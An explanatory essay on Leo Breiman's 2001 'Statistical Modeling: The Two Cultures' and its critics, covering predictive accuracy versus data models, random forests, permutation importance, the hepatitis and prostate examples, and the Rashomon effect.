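# Breiman's "Two Cultures" and the later dispute over rigor in deep learning

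## What Breiman argued in 2001

Statistical modeling means fitting a mathematical formula to data, either to predict new cases or to learn about the process that produced the data. In August 2001 the American statistician Leo Breiman published "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" in the journal *Statistical Science*. According to Breiman (2001), most statisticians began by assuming a probability model of the process and drew their conclusions from the fitted model. A small minority looked for whatever formula predicted new cases best, even if no one could interpret it, and Breiman thought the minority was mostly right. The journal printed the article with comments from four other statisticians and a rejoinder.

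A similar dispute arose later in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that fits neural networks with many layers. Some researchers complained that their field had working methods but little explanation of why they worked or when they would fail (a 2017 conference talk used the word "alchemy"). Their opponents answered that the results were real, that engineering has often advanced before theory, and that waiting for the theory would have held the field back.

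### A probabilist turned consultant

Breiman came to statistics from pure mathematics. He took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1954 and earned tenure as a probabilist at the University of California, Los Angeles, then resigned because he was "tired of doing theory". Adele Cutler, his student and later collaborator, recounts in *Remembering Leo Breiman* (2010) that he spent the next thirteen years as a consultant, with no formal training in statistics. He worked on identifying submarines from sonar returns, reading hand-sent Morse code, and finding the causes of freeway breakdowns and of delays in criminal trials. In 1980 he joined the statistics department at Berkeley.

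The decision tree, one of Breiman's best-known tools, dates from his consulting years. It is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about a case, where each answer determines the next question and the last answer leads to a prediction. Cutler traces the idea to a job in which Breiman had to distinguish types of ship by their radar profiles. The number of peaks in a profile changed with the ship's angle, so the profiles did not provide the fixed list of measurements that standard formulas need. When Breiman described the method to a prominent Berkeley statistician in the late 1970s, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

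Breiman describes two cultures of statistical modeling. He pictures nature as a black box that connects input variables x, such as yesterday's weather, to response variables y, such as today's ozone level. In the data modeling culture, the analyst assumes that the responses equal some function of the inputs, random noise and a set of parameters. This is a *data model*, a probability model that the analyst assumes generated the data. The analyst estimates the parameters from the data and takes the estimates as information about nature. Members of the algorithmic modeling culture look for a function f(x) whose outputs come close to nature's, and they make no claim about how the data arose. Breiman's examples of such *algorithmic models* were decision trees and neural networks.

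In Breiman's account, the two cultures also check their models differently. Data modelers use a yes-or-no test of whether the data are compatible with the model, while algorithmic modelers measure how well the model predicts. He estimated that 98 percent of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture and 2 percent to the algorithmic one, though he thought most algorithmic modelers worked outside statistics.

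These percentages are guesses. Bradley Efron, one of the commentators, replied that the prediction culture was a lot bigger than 2 percent around Stanford. David Cox, another commentator, thought Breiman's portrait of mainstream statistics was partly a caricature, and Breiman responded by pointing to the number of people who analyze data with canned software packages. A rough count from two decades later supports Breiman, at least on the journals. *Comments on "Two Cultures"* (He and Wang, 2021) reports that the phrase "prediction error" appeared in 16 articles in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* from 1998 to 2000, while "logistic regression", a standard data model for yes-or-no outcomes, appeared in 79. From 2018 to 2020, the counts were 86 and 138.

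### Two kinds of check, on a small example

Suppose an analyst has the floor area and monthly rent of 100 apartments. The analyst assumes that rent equals a fixed amount, plus a constant times the area, plus random noise that follows a bell curve of the same width for every apartment.

To measure predictive accuracy, she sets aside 20 apartments as a *test set* and fits the line to the other 80, the training set. The line might miss the 80 training rents by $90 on average and the 20 test rents by $120. The $120 figure is the one to trust because she didn't use the test rents to fit the line. A very wiggly curve could pass through all 80 training points and then miss the test rents by $300, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

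With only 100 apartments, setting aside 20 just for testing is wasteful. *Cross-validation* avoids this. She splits the data into ten groups of ten, fits the line to nine of the groups, predicts the tenth, and repeats until she has predicted every group once. Each prediction comes from a line fitted without that apartment, and she averages the errors.

Both procedures estimate the *generalization error*, the model's average error over an unlimited number of new apartments from the same source as the old ones. In symbols, it is E[L(Y, φ(X))], where φ is the fitted model, (X, Y) is a new case, L is the penalty for predicting φ(X) when the answer is Y, and E is the average over new cases. The estimate applies to next month's listings if they come from the same market, but it may not apply to another city.

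A *goodness-of-fit test* instead checks whether these 100 rents could plausibly have come from the assumed model. It usually uses the residuals, the differences between actual and fitted rents. If large apartments cost more than a straight line allows, the residuals will tend to be positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle. The test summarizes such patterns in a single number. It rejects the model if fewer than, say, 5 percent of samples from that model would produce a number that large, and passes it otherwise.

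The two checks can disagree. If rent depends mostly on things other than area, the line may pass the test and still miss by $400. With data on a million apartments, it may fail because of a slight curvature that changes the predicted rent by only two dollars. A pass means only that the test detected no problem. How strongly that supports the line depends on the test's *power*, the probability that it rejects a wrong model.

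### The ozone forecast and the chlorine tree

Breiman said that his views grew out of problems he had worked on for clients, and he described two of them at length.

In the 1960s ozone became a serious health problem in the Los Angeles Basin. On the worst days the authorities told government employees not to drive to work and kept children off the playgrounds. They issued these alerts in the morning, but twelve hours' notice would have been more useful. In the mid-1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) funded a large project to find out whether ozone could be forecast that far ahead. Weekday traffic in the basin varied by only a few percent, so the differences between days had to come from the weather. The project collected daily and hourly readings of more than 450 meteorological variables over seven years, some from stations as far away as Oregon and Arizona.

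Breiman and his colleagues used the first five years of data for fitting and kept the last two as a test set. They ran large linear regressions, dropped the variables that contributed little, added squares and products of the ones that remained, and pruned again. The final formula raised too many false alarms, and Breiman wrote that he regretted not being able to go back to the problem with the tools of 2001. The project therefore provides little evidence for algorithmic models, since the newer tools were never tried on it. It does show why a test set is useful, because the team used the two withheld years to discover the formula's failure before anyone relied on it to close a playground.

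The chlorine project went better. The EPA sampled thousands of compounds a year for toxicity. A machine could cheaply record a compound's mass spectrum, which shows how often fragments of each weight appear when the molecule breaks up. But working out the compound's structure from the spectrum took a trained chemist, and there were not enough chemists. Since many toxic compounds contain halogens such as chlorine, the agency asked for a method for detecting chlorine from the spectrum alone. It had the spectra and known structures of 30,000 compounds.

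Breiman set aside 5,000 of them at random as a test set. He first tried discriminant analysis, a classical method that separates two groups with a line or a simple curve. But a spectrum has one entry for each unit of the molecule's weight, and the weights ranged from 30 to over 10,000, so once again there was no fixed list of inputs. He then studied how chlorine shows up in a mass spectrum and used what he learned to write 1,500 yes-or-no questions that applied to molecules of any size. A decision tree built from these questions was right 95 percent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without it.

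This success depended on knowledge as well as data, since a good deal of chemistry went into the questions. But Breiman did not use a probability model of how molecules break up.

### The charge against data models

When Breiman returned to the university, he found that nearly every journal article began by assuming that some stated model had generated the data. He objected that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only to the extent that the model resembles nature. He called this a truism, and thought that enthusiasm for models had led people to ignore it.

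His main exhibit was linear regression,

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_M x_M + ε,

in which each coefficient b gives the change in the response for one unit of an input, with the other inputs held fixed, and ε is bell-curve noise. Some decades earlier, a well-known member of a university statistics department (Breiman gives no name) had used it to find out whether a faculty's salaries discriminated by gender. The study went through all the personnel files and recorded salary together with 25 other variables that described academic performance, among them papers published, the quality of the journals, and teaching. Gender entered as a two-valued input. Its coefficient came out significant at the 5 percent level, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination.

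"Significant at the 5 percent level" means that if the linear model were true and gender's real coefficient were zero, an estimate at least that far from zero would turn up in fewer than one sample in twenty. This interpretation depends on the linear model being true. If the tenth paper raises a salary a good deal and the fiftieth hardly at all, the straight-line formula puts the wrong value on papers. If men and women also differ in how many papers they have, part of that error can end up in the gender coefficient. Breiman had more basic doubts as well, such as what larger population the "sample" represented, which was not obvious because the files covered the entire faculty. He did not reanalyze the salaries or claim that the finding was false, so the case supports only the conclusion that the evidence was weaker than people took it to be.

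Breiman argued that data modelers' standard methods for checking a model are poor. He had once simulated a regression problem with seven inputs and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, so he knew how wrong a linear model would be. Standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject the linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. He thought examining residuals was no better, and recalled a 1993 seminar at which William Cleveland, one of the founders of residual analysis, admitted that it could not uncover a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions. Goodness-of-fit tests also no longer apply if the analyst has adjusted the model after looking at the data, for example by dropping variables.

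The simulation alone would not convince a skeptic, since the article gives neither the sample size nor a measure of "extreme". But theory supports the same conclusion. With seven inputs, a straight-line model can be wrong because of curvature in any one of them, an interaction between any of 21 pairs, or something more complicated. A test for all of these at once has to allow for chance patterns in all of them, so a departure in any one must be large to produce a rejection.

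On this point Breiman cited an unpublished manuscript, which came out five years later as Bickel, Ritov and Stoker (2006), *Tailor-made tests for goodness of fit to semiparametric hypotheses*. They consider departures from the model that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of cases, n, grows, which is about the smallest size that any test can detect. Some standard tests have a little power against such departures in every direction but nearly all of it in a few, which the analyst often has not chosen. For instance, the Kolmogorov test of whether numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 mainly detects samples in which too many or too few lie below one half. Other tests divide their power equally among the directions and so have almost none in each. They describe getting reasonable power in more than a few directions at once as "hopeless".

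Breiman was right that the standard tests of a model's adequacy were weak, and few people disputed this in 2001. Even Cox, the harshest of the commentators, wrote that unfocused tests of this kind are rarely helpful. People disagreed about whether to replace them with a measurement of predictive accuracy, as Breiman proposed, or with more thought about the model. Bickel and colleagues concluded that analysts should instead build better tests by deciding which departures from the model would matter for the scientific question, aiming the test at those, and keeping a little power to detect gross failures elsewhere.

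Breiman preferred measuring predictive accuracy to using a yes-or-no test partly because accuracy comes in degrees. A yes-or-no test with little power will pass many models that contradict one another and gives no way to rank them. Breiman suggested putting the same x into nature's box and the model's box and seeing how close the two outputs are. This separates models that predict well from those that predict badly, even if both passed the test. It does not always identify a single best model, because very different models often have about the same error on a test set, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film.

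### How far he went, and who objected

Breiman wrote that he was "not against data models per se". In his rejoinder he said he would use one when scientists knew the mechanism well enough that only the parameters were missing. He would also use a simple model when there was too little data to settle a complex question, either to suggest what data to collect next or because a policy decision could not wait. He objected to the habit of using only data models, which he thought had shut statisticians out of speech recognition, image recognition and other new problems that computer scientists and physicists were solving.

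The article's tone was less accommodating than this list, and the replies responded to both. Cox, of Oxford, disagreed with its main argument. He wanted analysis to start from a question or hypothesis and to use models that connect the data with an underlying process. Efron, of Stanford, welcomed the new algorithms and the theoretical work they would require, but held that prediction by itself is only occasionally enough and that the point of science is to open black boxes. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, reported that his firm had used algorithmic modeling since the 1960s. He rejected Breiman's "Occam dilemma," the claim that accuracy conflicts with interpretability. Emanuel Parzen, of Texas A&M University, agreed that the practice of regression needed reform, and objected mainly that statistics has more than two cultures.

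Richard Olshen, a friend who had written the standard book on decision trees with Breiman, Jerome Friedman and Charles Stone, had mixed views of the 2001 article. In *Remembering Leo Breiman*, written after Breiman's death, he called the article's attitude "somewhat unfortunate" and agreed with Cox about starting from a question. But he thought Breiman's critique was correct for the analysis of survival times, because predicting how long the next patient will live matters far more than testing a hypothesis about past patients.

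### Whether there are two cultures

Parzen believed that statistics has many cultures. At workshops on Bayesian methods, robust methods or maximum entropy, he had found that people kept asking why all statisticians didn't think like them. He also recommended a culture of his own, built on quantiles (the values below which a given share of the data falls). Breiman did not dispute this much, but answered that he liked his division because it was clear cut: "are you modeling the inside of the box or not?" By that criterion, he put the Bayesians with the data modelers.

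The criterion is hard to apply to Bayesian methods. A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over the parameters, called the prior, and updates it with the data. This looks like modeling the inside of the box, but Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, points out that the analyst need not believe the model. The analyst may use the prior to keep a formula with very many parameters from fitting the noise in the data. Statisticians call this regularization, and other methods can achieve it with penalties or cross-validation.

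Gelman gives an example from the coronavirus pandemic. Several studies had calibrated the same kind of test, and a prominent analysis had pooled their data. He and a colleague instead used a hierarchical model, which lets each study have its own error rates but pulls them partway toward a common value. They knew the model wasn't true, but it let them use more of the information. He writes that hierarchical Bayesian models and forests of decision trees are, in this sense, "sisters under the skin". Both belong to an approach he calls complex modeling, in which the analyst gets as close to the data as possible. He contrasts this approach, which includes both of Breiman's cultures, with the econometricians' habit of settling for a simple quantity, such as an average treatment effect, that they can estimate robustly even when the model is wrong.

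Gelman also thinks that Breiman did not know the Bayesian work. In 1997 Breiman wrote that in thirteen years of consulting he had never seen a Bayesian method applied to real data, and he asked for a success story. Gelman replies that there were already many in psychometrics, political science and toxicology, and that Breiman made no serious attempt to look for them.

Gelman seems to be right about the classification, and Breiman's own career supplies a second case against it. The ozone team ran linear regressions, the textbook data model, and judged them by two years of withheld data. Whether that was data modeling depends on what the analyst claims for the formula and how he checks the claim, not on the formula itself. Similarly, He and Wang observe that statisticians often write down a data model just as a starting point for a procedure, without supposing that it describes nature, and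 that the two kinds of model are no longer easy to tell apart. Breiman's question about the inside of the box is still useful for examining a particular analysis, but less useful for sorting people or techniques. The 98 percent probably included many who would have answered it differently at different times.

Later writers have divided the field in other ways. *Data Science* (2025) counts five overlapping cultures. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) proposes a "third culture" concerned with intervention, arguing that Breiman treated prediction as the end goal when it is a means to action. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, places herself outside both of his cultures, since she fits models for accuracy but also wants them small enough to read. Her case shows that whether a model describes nature is a separate question from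 whether a person can follow it, a distinction the box picture tends to hide.

### Nature, the fitted model and the training method

Breiman named information about nature as one of the two goals of data analysis, and argued that a more accurate model gives more reliable information. Readers sometimes think, however, that he had given up on understanding. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) groups him with Vladimir Vapnik, one of the creators of the support vector machine (another algorithmic method), as someone for whom the explanatory side of a model was not central. This is a fair description of the algorithmic culture, but it fits Breiman's own aims badly.

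"Understanding" is ambiguous here because there are at least three things one could understand. The first is nature, the process behind the data. The second is the fitted model, or how this particular formula gets from inputs to outputs. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can follow how the model does this, and *opacity* is the lack of interpretability, whatever the cause. The third is the training method, the procedure that produced the model from the data. Someone understands the method if they can explain why the models it produces predict well and when they will not.

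An analyst can understand a training method and the fitted model without understanding nature. In the salary study, statisticians thoroughly understood the training method (least squares, about two centuries old) and anyone could read the fitted equation, but how the university set its salaries remained an open question. Data modelers hope that their equation is right, so that reading it tells them how nature works. Breiman gave up that hope for complex problems. He wrote that an analyst with a large neural network or a forest of a hundred trees faces two black boxes, and that the analyst's own is only slightly less inscrutable than nature's. He proposed extracting information about nature from the opaque model without first making the model readable.

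He was much less relaxed about the training method. As he described it, theory in the algorithmic culture studies algorithms instead of models of nature, including whether they converge and what makes them predict well. It assumes only that the cases in the data are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. In 2001 that theory had large gaps, and Breiman was bothered most by the lack of an explanation for boosting, which builds a sequence of simple predictors, each giving extra weight to the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. When he ran the best-known version, AdaBoost, far past the point where it stopped making errors on the training set, it predicted better than his own method of averaging trees on a number of real data sets. By the usual reasoning, it should have been overfitting by then. He told Cutler that explaining it had become like a search for the Holy Grail, and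 he headed one section of a 2000 article "My kingdom for some good theory". He wrote a series of papers on the problem.

Despite his reservations, Efron read the 2001 article as a call for more theory of this kind. The later complaint about deep learning was also mostly about the training method, and the people who made it all belonged to the algorithmic culture under Breiman's division.

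## The hepatitis data: what an accurate black box reveals

Breiman supported his proposal to extract information from opaque models with three medical and genetic examples. The most detailed uses data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Biostatisticians had told him that doctors can interpret logistic regression, and that doctors would choose interpretability over accuracy if they had to. Breiman thought this was the wrong choice to put to them, because the goal "is not interpretability, but accurate information," and reading a simple model is only one way to get that information.

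### How a random forest works

The opaque model was a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees. To grow one tree from the hepatitis data, the computer draws 155 times from the 155 patients, putting each patient back before the next draw. In the resulting bootstrap sample, some patients appear several times and about 37 percent do not appear at all. The computer then builds the tree one question at a time, at each step looking for the best question among only a few randomly chosen variables. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, puts the usual number at about the square root of the total number of variables, which here would be four. After growing a hundred or more trees, the computer runs a new patient's data through each one and uses the majority prediction.

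Trees that use different data and variables make partly different mistakes, so a vote among them cancels some of the mistakes. On each of ten public data sets, Breiman's forests had lower error rates than single trees. The gain was small for diabetes (24.2 percent against 25.3) and large for recognizing letters (3.4 percent against 12.4). He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow a hundred trees at once.

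To get information out of a forest, he measured *variable importance*, or how much the predictions depend on one input. Each tree has a small test set of its own, the patients its bootstrap sample left out. The computer runs them down the tree and counts the errors. It then shuffles one variable, say variable 12, among these patients, so that each of them gets someone else's value of variable 12 and keeps the other 18 values. It runs them down the same tree again. If shuffling raises the errors over the whole forest from 20 percent to 28 percent, variable 12 has an importance of 40 percent, the relative increase. In symbols, the importance of variable j is the sum over cases of

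L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ′ is case i after the shuffling of variable j, and Breiman expressed this as a percentage of the original error. The method is now called permutation importance, and it works with any model, because it needs only the model's predictions.

### The error rates

Breiman compared the forest with logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of death, p:

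log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₉x₁₉.

He estimated both error rates by cross-validation, averaging over 100 random splits that each withheld a tenth of the patients. The table adds the approximate number of errors each rate implies among 155 patients.

| Model | Error rate | Errors in 155 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% | 27 |
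| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Logistic regression, variable 17 | 19.3% | 30 |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% | 19 |
| Random forest, variable 12 or 17 alone | 14.3% | 22 |

The usual way to find the important variables in a logistic regression is to divide each weight by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. This pointed to variables 7 and 11, but a logistic regression on those two alone did worse than predicting that everyone survives. In the forest, shuffling pointed to variables 12 and 17. A forest on either one was nearly as good as the full forest, and using both was no better than using one. The two were highly correlated, and Breiman concluded that they were surrogates for each other and that either one alone provided virtually all of the predictive capability. By his own figures,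 the share was closer to three quarters, since the full forest makes about 13 fewer errors than predicting survival for everyone and the forest on one variable makes about ten fewer.

Breiman thought this explained why an earlier selection of variables from the same data had been unstable. Peter Gregory of Stanford Medical School had analyzed the data and picked out variables 6, 12, 14 and 19. In 1983 Persi Diaconis and Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples. None of the four variables was selected in more than 60 percent of the samples, and they warned readers not to take Gregory's list too seriously. Breiman reasoned that a model that includes either variable 12 or variable 17 gains little from adding the other, so neither is selected very often. One or the other did appear in seven of the ten samples listed in the 1983 article.

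The forest was probably better than the full logistic regression, but a data set of 155 patients is too small to settle it. The forest misclassified about eight fewer patients, a gap of five percentage points, and each error rate taken separately has a standard error of about three points. Averaging over 100 splits removes the luck of the split, but not the luck of which 155 patients are in the data. Because both models predicted the same patients, a sharper test looks only at the patients on whom they disagreed. Breiman does not report how many there were. If there were 12 and the forest was right about ten of them, two equally good models would produce a division at least this lopsided about 4 percent of the time. If there were 24 and the forest was right about 16, it would happen about 15 percent of the time. The forest's advantage over predicting survival for everyone (19 errors against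 32) is more secure. On variable 12 alone, the forest and logistic regression differ by two patients, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

The check on variables 12 and 17 is also partly circular. Breiman used data from all 155 patients to choose them and then tested them on the same patients, so the single-variable error rates are probably a little too low. Variables 7 and 11 failed even with the same advantage.

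### From accuracy to information

Breiman used these error rates to support his view that more accurate models give more reliable information about nature. Logistic regression lowered the error rate only from 20.6 to 17.4 percent. He argued that it was therefore extracting little from the data, which might explain why it missed the important variables. An analyst who had not measured the error might have trusted its ranking of the variables.

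This is a good argument for measuring the error, but information can be reliable even when prediction is weak. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 50,000 patients and a placebo to another 50,000, and 18 percent of the drug group die, against 20 percent of the placebo group. The trial leaves almost no doubt that the drug works. But knowing who took it does not correct any predictions, because the best prediction for every patient is still survival.

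The hepatitis figures also provide less support for algorithmic models than Breiman suggested. Logistic regression made about 24 errors with variable 12 alone and 27 with all 19 variables. Both are data models of the same form, so the larger one did worse at least partly because it had to estimate 19 weights from 32 deaths. Diaconis and Efron had warned against fitting that many variables to 155 patients. Breiman quoted their warning as one that newer methods had made unnecessary. That may be true of forests, but his own results support the warning for logistic regression. When he plotted variables 12 and 17 against the forest's probability of death, the curves were almost straight, close to what a simple model would have produced. Gregory's list, which Breiman assumed came from logistic regression, already included variable 12.

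The forest added the finding that variable 17 could take the place of variable 12, without anyone choosing variables beforehand. This is useful, but it does not explain the disease. Breiman refers to the variables only by number and does not discuss what they measure or why they would be associated with death.

### What "important" means

Efron, who knew the data well, reported in his comment on Breiman that variable 12 or 17 had appeared in 60 percent of the bootstrap samples, while variable 19 alone had appeared in 59 percent. Breiman's explanation was therefore incomplete, because variable 19, which the forest had not singled out, appeared nearly as often as his two variables combined.

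Efron asked in what sense any of these variables was "important" or "not important". In the hepatitis data, the answer depends on the measure. Variables 7 and 11 had the largest weights relative to their uncertainty, shuffling variables 12 and 17 increased prediction error the most, and variable 19 came up most often in analysts' selection procedures. Efron also pointed out that Gregory had wanted to understand the medical basis of hepatitis as well as to predict deaths.

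Hoadley liked Breiman's measure but doubted that anyone could measure importance at all. He argued that if a variable is important in one black box, another algorithm with a different set of inputs can predict equally well without it, so the variable is unimportant in the second black box. He based this on his experience of modeling contests, in which each side could always improve on the other's latest score. That experience doesn't prove his claim, which must fail when one variable carries information that the others lack. But the hepatitis data fit the claim, since a forest on variable 17 does as well as a forest on variable 12. Breiman's measure describes a variable's importance in one fitted model, and he himself stressed that many models may fit equally well.

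Breiman conceded much of this. He wrote that the question had puzzled him on and off for quite a while, and that importance did not yet have "a satisfactory theoretical definition". If importance is measured by how much worse the predictions get when a variable is deleted, two highly correlated variables can both look useless, because the model can use either one in place of the other. Shuffling shows that both matter, because a tree that relies on variable 12 cannot switch to variable 17 when variable 12 is shuffled. Breiman counted this in favor of his measure, but later work found that the measure has a serious flaw when variables are highly correlated.

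### Shuffling correlated variables

Shuffling a variable breaks its connection with the outcome, but also its connection with the other variables. Suppose a model uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men, and the importance score then depends on what the model happens to predict for them. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this is why permutation importance tends to exaggerate correlated variables, a problem that several earlier studies had noticed. They simulated data from a formula they knew:

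y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise.

All ten inputs ranged from 0 to 1, so the coefficients give the correct order of importance. With 2,000 cases and independent inputs, random forests, small neural networks and linear regression all recovered that order. Hooker and Mentch then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9. Linear regression still got the order right, but the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficients, and often above x₉, which has a larger one.

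When x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, the data contain hardly any cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂. Shuffling one of the variables creates many such cases, so the forest has to extrapolate. Its trees base their predictions on distant cases, some with both values high and some with both low. The predictions can therefore change a great deal even if the shuffled variable has no effect. In a smaller simulation, y depended only on x₁, but the forest's predictions also depended on x₂ in regions without data.

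Linear regression avoids the problem because its expected importance for input j is 2bⱼ² Σᵢ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)², where bⱼ is the fitted coefficient and x̄ⱼ is the input's average. This formula does not include the correlation between inputs. But linear regression also had an advantage because the true relation in this simulation was linear. If the relation had been curved, linear regression could have extrapolated badly too.

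Since variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, their scores in the hepatitis forest are probably too high. Breiman's separate runs on each variable involved no shuffling, so this flaw does not affect them, and they still give reason to think that either variable predicts death fairly well by itself. The other 17 variables may matter more than their scores suggest.

One remedy is to shuffle only the part of a variable that the other variables cannot predict. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, convert each variable to a bell-curve scale, predict it from the others, shuffle the prediction errors, and convert the results back. In their example with two highly correlated variables, the artificial cases stay among the real ones. They prove that the artificial cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the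 dependence among the variables has a form called a Gaussian copula.

The new method also changes the question, because its score measures what a variable adds to the information in all the others. Two near-duplicates would both score low, although a doctor who could measure only one of them might find it very useful. The new score therefore suits someone deciding which test to drop, but not someone deciding which single test to buy. The repair makes an analyst choose a meaning for "important", but it does not answer Efron's question about what the word means.

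### Statistical tests from forests

In 2001 Efron expected the interest in prediction to invigorate traditional statistical inference, and with random forests this has happened. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, review the results. If each tree uses a random subsample of the data instead of a bootstrap sample, a forest's prediction for a given case approximately follows a bell curve from one data set to another:

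(f̂(x) − η(x)) / ζ(x) ~ N(0, 1).

Here f̂(x) is the forest's prediction, η(x) is its average over data sets, and ζ(x) is its standard deviation. An analyst can use ζ(x) to put a confidence interval around a prediction. However, the interval is for η(x), the forest's average prediction, which is close to the true average outcome only if the forest's systematic error is small.

The same theory gives a test of whether a variable matters. The analyst grows one forest on the original data, shuffles the variable's values, grows a second forest on the shuffled data, and compares the two forests' predictions. The second forest can rely on other variables instead, so the test comes closer to measuring whether one could predict as well without the shuffled one. It is still imperfect because shuffling also breaks the variable's connection with the other inputs.

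Mentch and Hooker describe a study that used 25,727 birdwatching records from six wildlife refuges to test whether temperature affects the fall migration of tree swallows. Temperature follows the calendar so closely that shuffling the temperatures would have produced warm days in December. The researchers therefore replaced each day's maximum temperature with its difference from the average for that date and place. They found strong evidence of an effect at four of the six refuges. An algorithmic model handled the complicated patterns of place and season, but the researchers needed some knowledge of weather and birds to design a sensible test.

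They also report a result that complicates Breiman's link between accuracy and information. When the data are noisy, adding variables made of random numbers can make a forest substantially more accurate, seemingly because the extra randomness works as regularization. A test of whether these variables improve prediction will then correctly show that they do, although they are unrelated to the outcome. Mentch and Hooker conclude that the question Breiman objected to, "What is your model for the data?", becomes essential, because without it the analyst cannot tell a property of the world from a property of the algorithm.

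### Prediction, estimation and attribution

Nearly twenty years after the exchange, Efron wrote that Breiman had been "more prescient than me" about the rise of prediction algorithms. But he thought people were confusing three tasks. *Prediction* means guessing the outcome for new cases. *Estimation* means recovering the underlying relation between inputs and outcome, without the noise. *Attribution* means deciding which individual inputs have a real association with the outcome, which doesn't by itself show that they cause it.

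He argued that prediction is the easiest of the three and gave an example using 25 draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown center. The median of the draws has an average squared error 57 percent larger than the mean's as an estimate of the center, but only 2 percent larger as a prediction of the next draw. Most of the error in predicting a new draw comes from the draw's own randomness, which neither method can reduce, so a poor estimate of the center adds little error.

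His main example was a prostate cancer study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 patients and 50 healthy men. He fitted a random forest to a random half of the men and tested it on the other 51, where it made one error. When he repeated this with other random splits, the most common result was two errors. The forest used 348 genes and ranked them by importance, with gene 1031 first.

The forest could predict accurately without the genes at the top of this list, though a reader might naturally take them to be the ones most closely involved in the disease. Efron removed gene 1031 and grew the forest again, and this time it made no errors. He then removed the top five genes, the top ten, and so on up to all 348. The number of errors varied between zero and three, and it was zero with all 348 removed. That last forest used 364 other genes. When he removed those too, for a total of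 712, the next forest made one error.

So no gene on the list was necessary, and each gene's high rank had depended on which other genes were available. This is Hoadley's argument on a larger scale. Efron attributed this to a great many genes being weakly associated with prostate cancer, which the forest can combine in many ways. He supported this with a calculation for an idealized study with a few active genes and many inactive ones. In that study, accurate prediction becomes possible once the number of active genes is on the order of the square root of the number of inactive genes, but effective attribution requires the number of active genes to be proportional to the number of inactive ones.

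He also tried the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. It predicted much worse than the forest, with 13 errors in the 51 test cases. But when he fitted it to all 102 men, he thought it gave useful indications of which genes were important, and the patients and the healthy men differed strongly on the 29 genes it ranked highest. This is evidence against assuming that the better predictor is also the better guide to individual genes, though it does not prove that the lasso was right, because nobody knows which genes are truly important.

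Breiman's proposal partly succeeds here. The forest showed that the information about who had cancer was spread over hundreds of genes, which a method that looked for a few strong ones could have missed. An accurate black box can reveal the overall pattern in the data without being informative about any particular input.

Even the pattern may not be entirely about cancer. Efron repeated the test without random splitting, fitting the forest to the men with the lowest identification numbers and testing it on those with the highest. The error rate rose from 2 percent to 24 percent, or 12 errors in 51. He suspected that the numbers followed the order in which the men had joined the study, and that procedures had changed slightly over time. A random split mixes early and late cases, so it hides any such change. Efron wrote that he would worry about recommending the original forest to a friend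 concerned about prostate cancer.

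## Many models, equal accuracy: from linear regression to deep networks

Efron could delete hundreds of genes from his data, grow another random forest, and predict about as well as before. This was an example of the *Rashomon effect*, Breiman's 2001 term for the existence of many equally good models. He named it after a film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories.

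His simplest example was a linear regression. Suppose an analyst has 30 input variables and wants the best equation that uses only five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five. Analysts usually pick the equation with the lowest error, but Breiman wrote that there are generally many others within 1 percent of it. He gave three possible equations as an illustration:

y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇

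y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂

y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

Only variable 8 appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is 22 times larger in the third than in the first. Someone who had seen only the first equation might study variable 12 for years, although the other two equations predict as well without it.

Equations this different can have the same error when the inputs are correlated, as variables 12 and 17 were in the hepatitis data. A test set also cannot reliably detect very small differences. If one classifier is wrong 20 percent of the time and another 20.2 percent, they differ by two cases in a thousand, which could easily be luck.

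Breiman found the same effect in a neural network. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until no small change reduces the error, a point called a minimum. He trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the starting weights. The runs reached 32 distinct minima with about the same test error, and each gave a different picture of how the inputs affected the output.

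### Instability and averaging

When many models have nearly the same error, a slight change in the data can alter which one is best. Breiman called this *instability*. Removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could give him a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He warned that the common medical practice of cutting a regression from, say, 15 variables to four has the same weakness. With slightly different patients, the analyst may well select a different four and reach a different conclusion about what matters.

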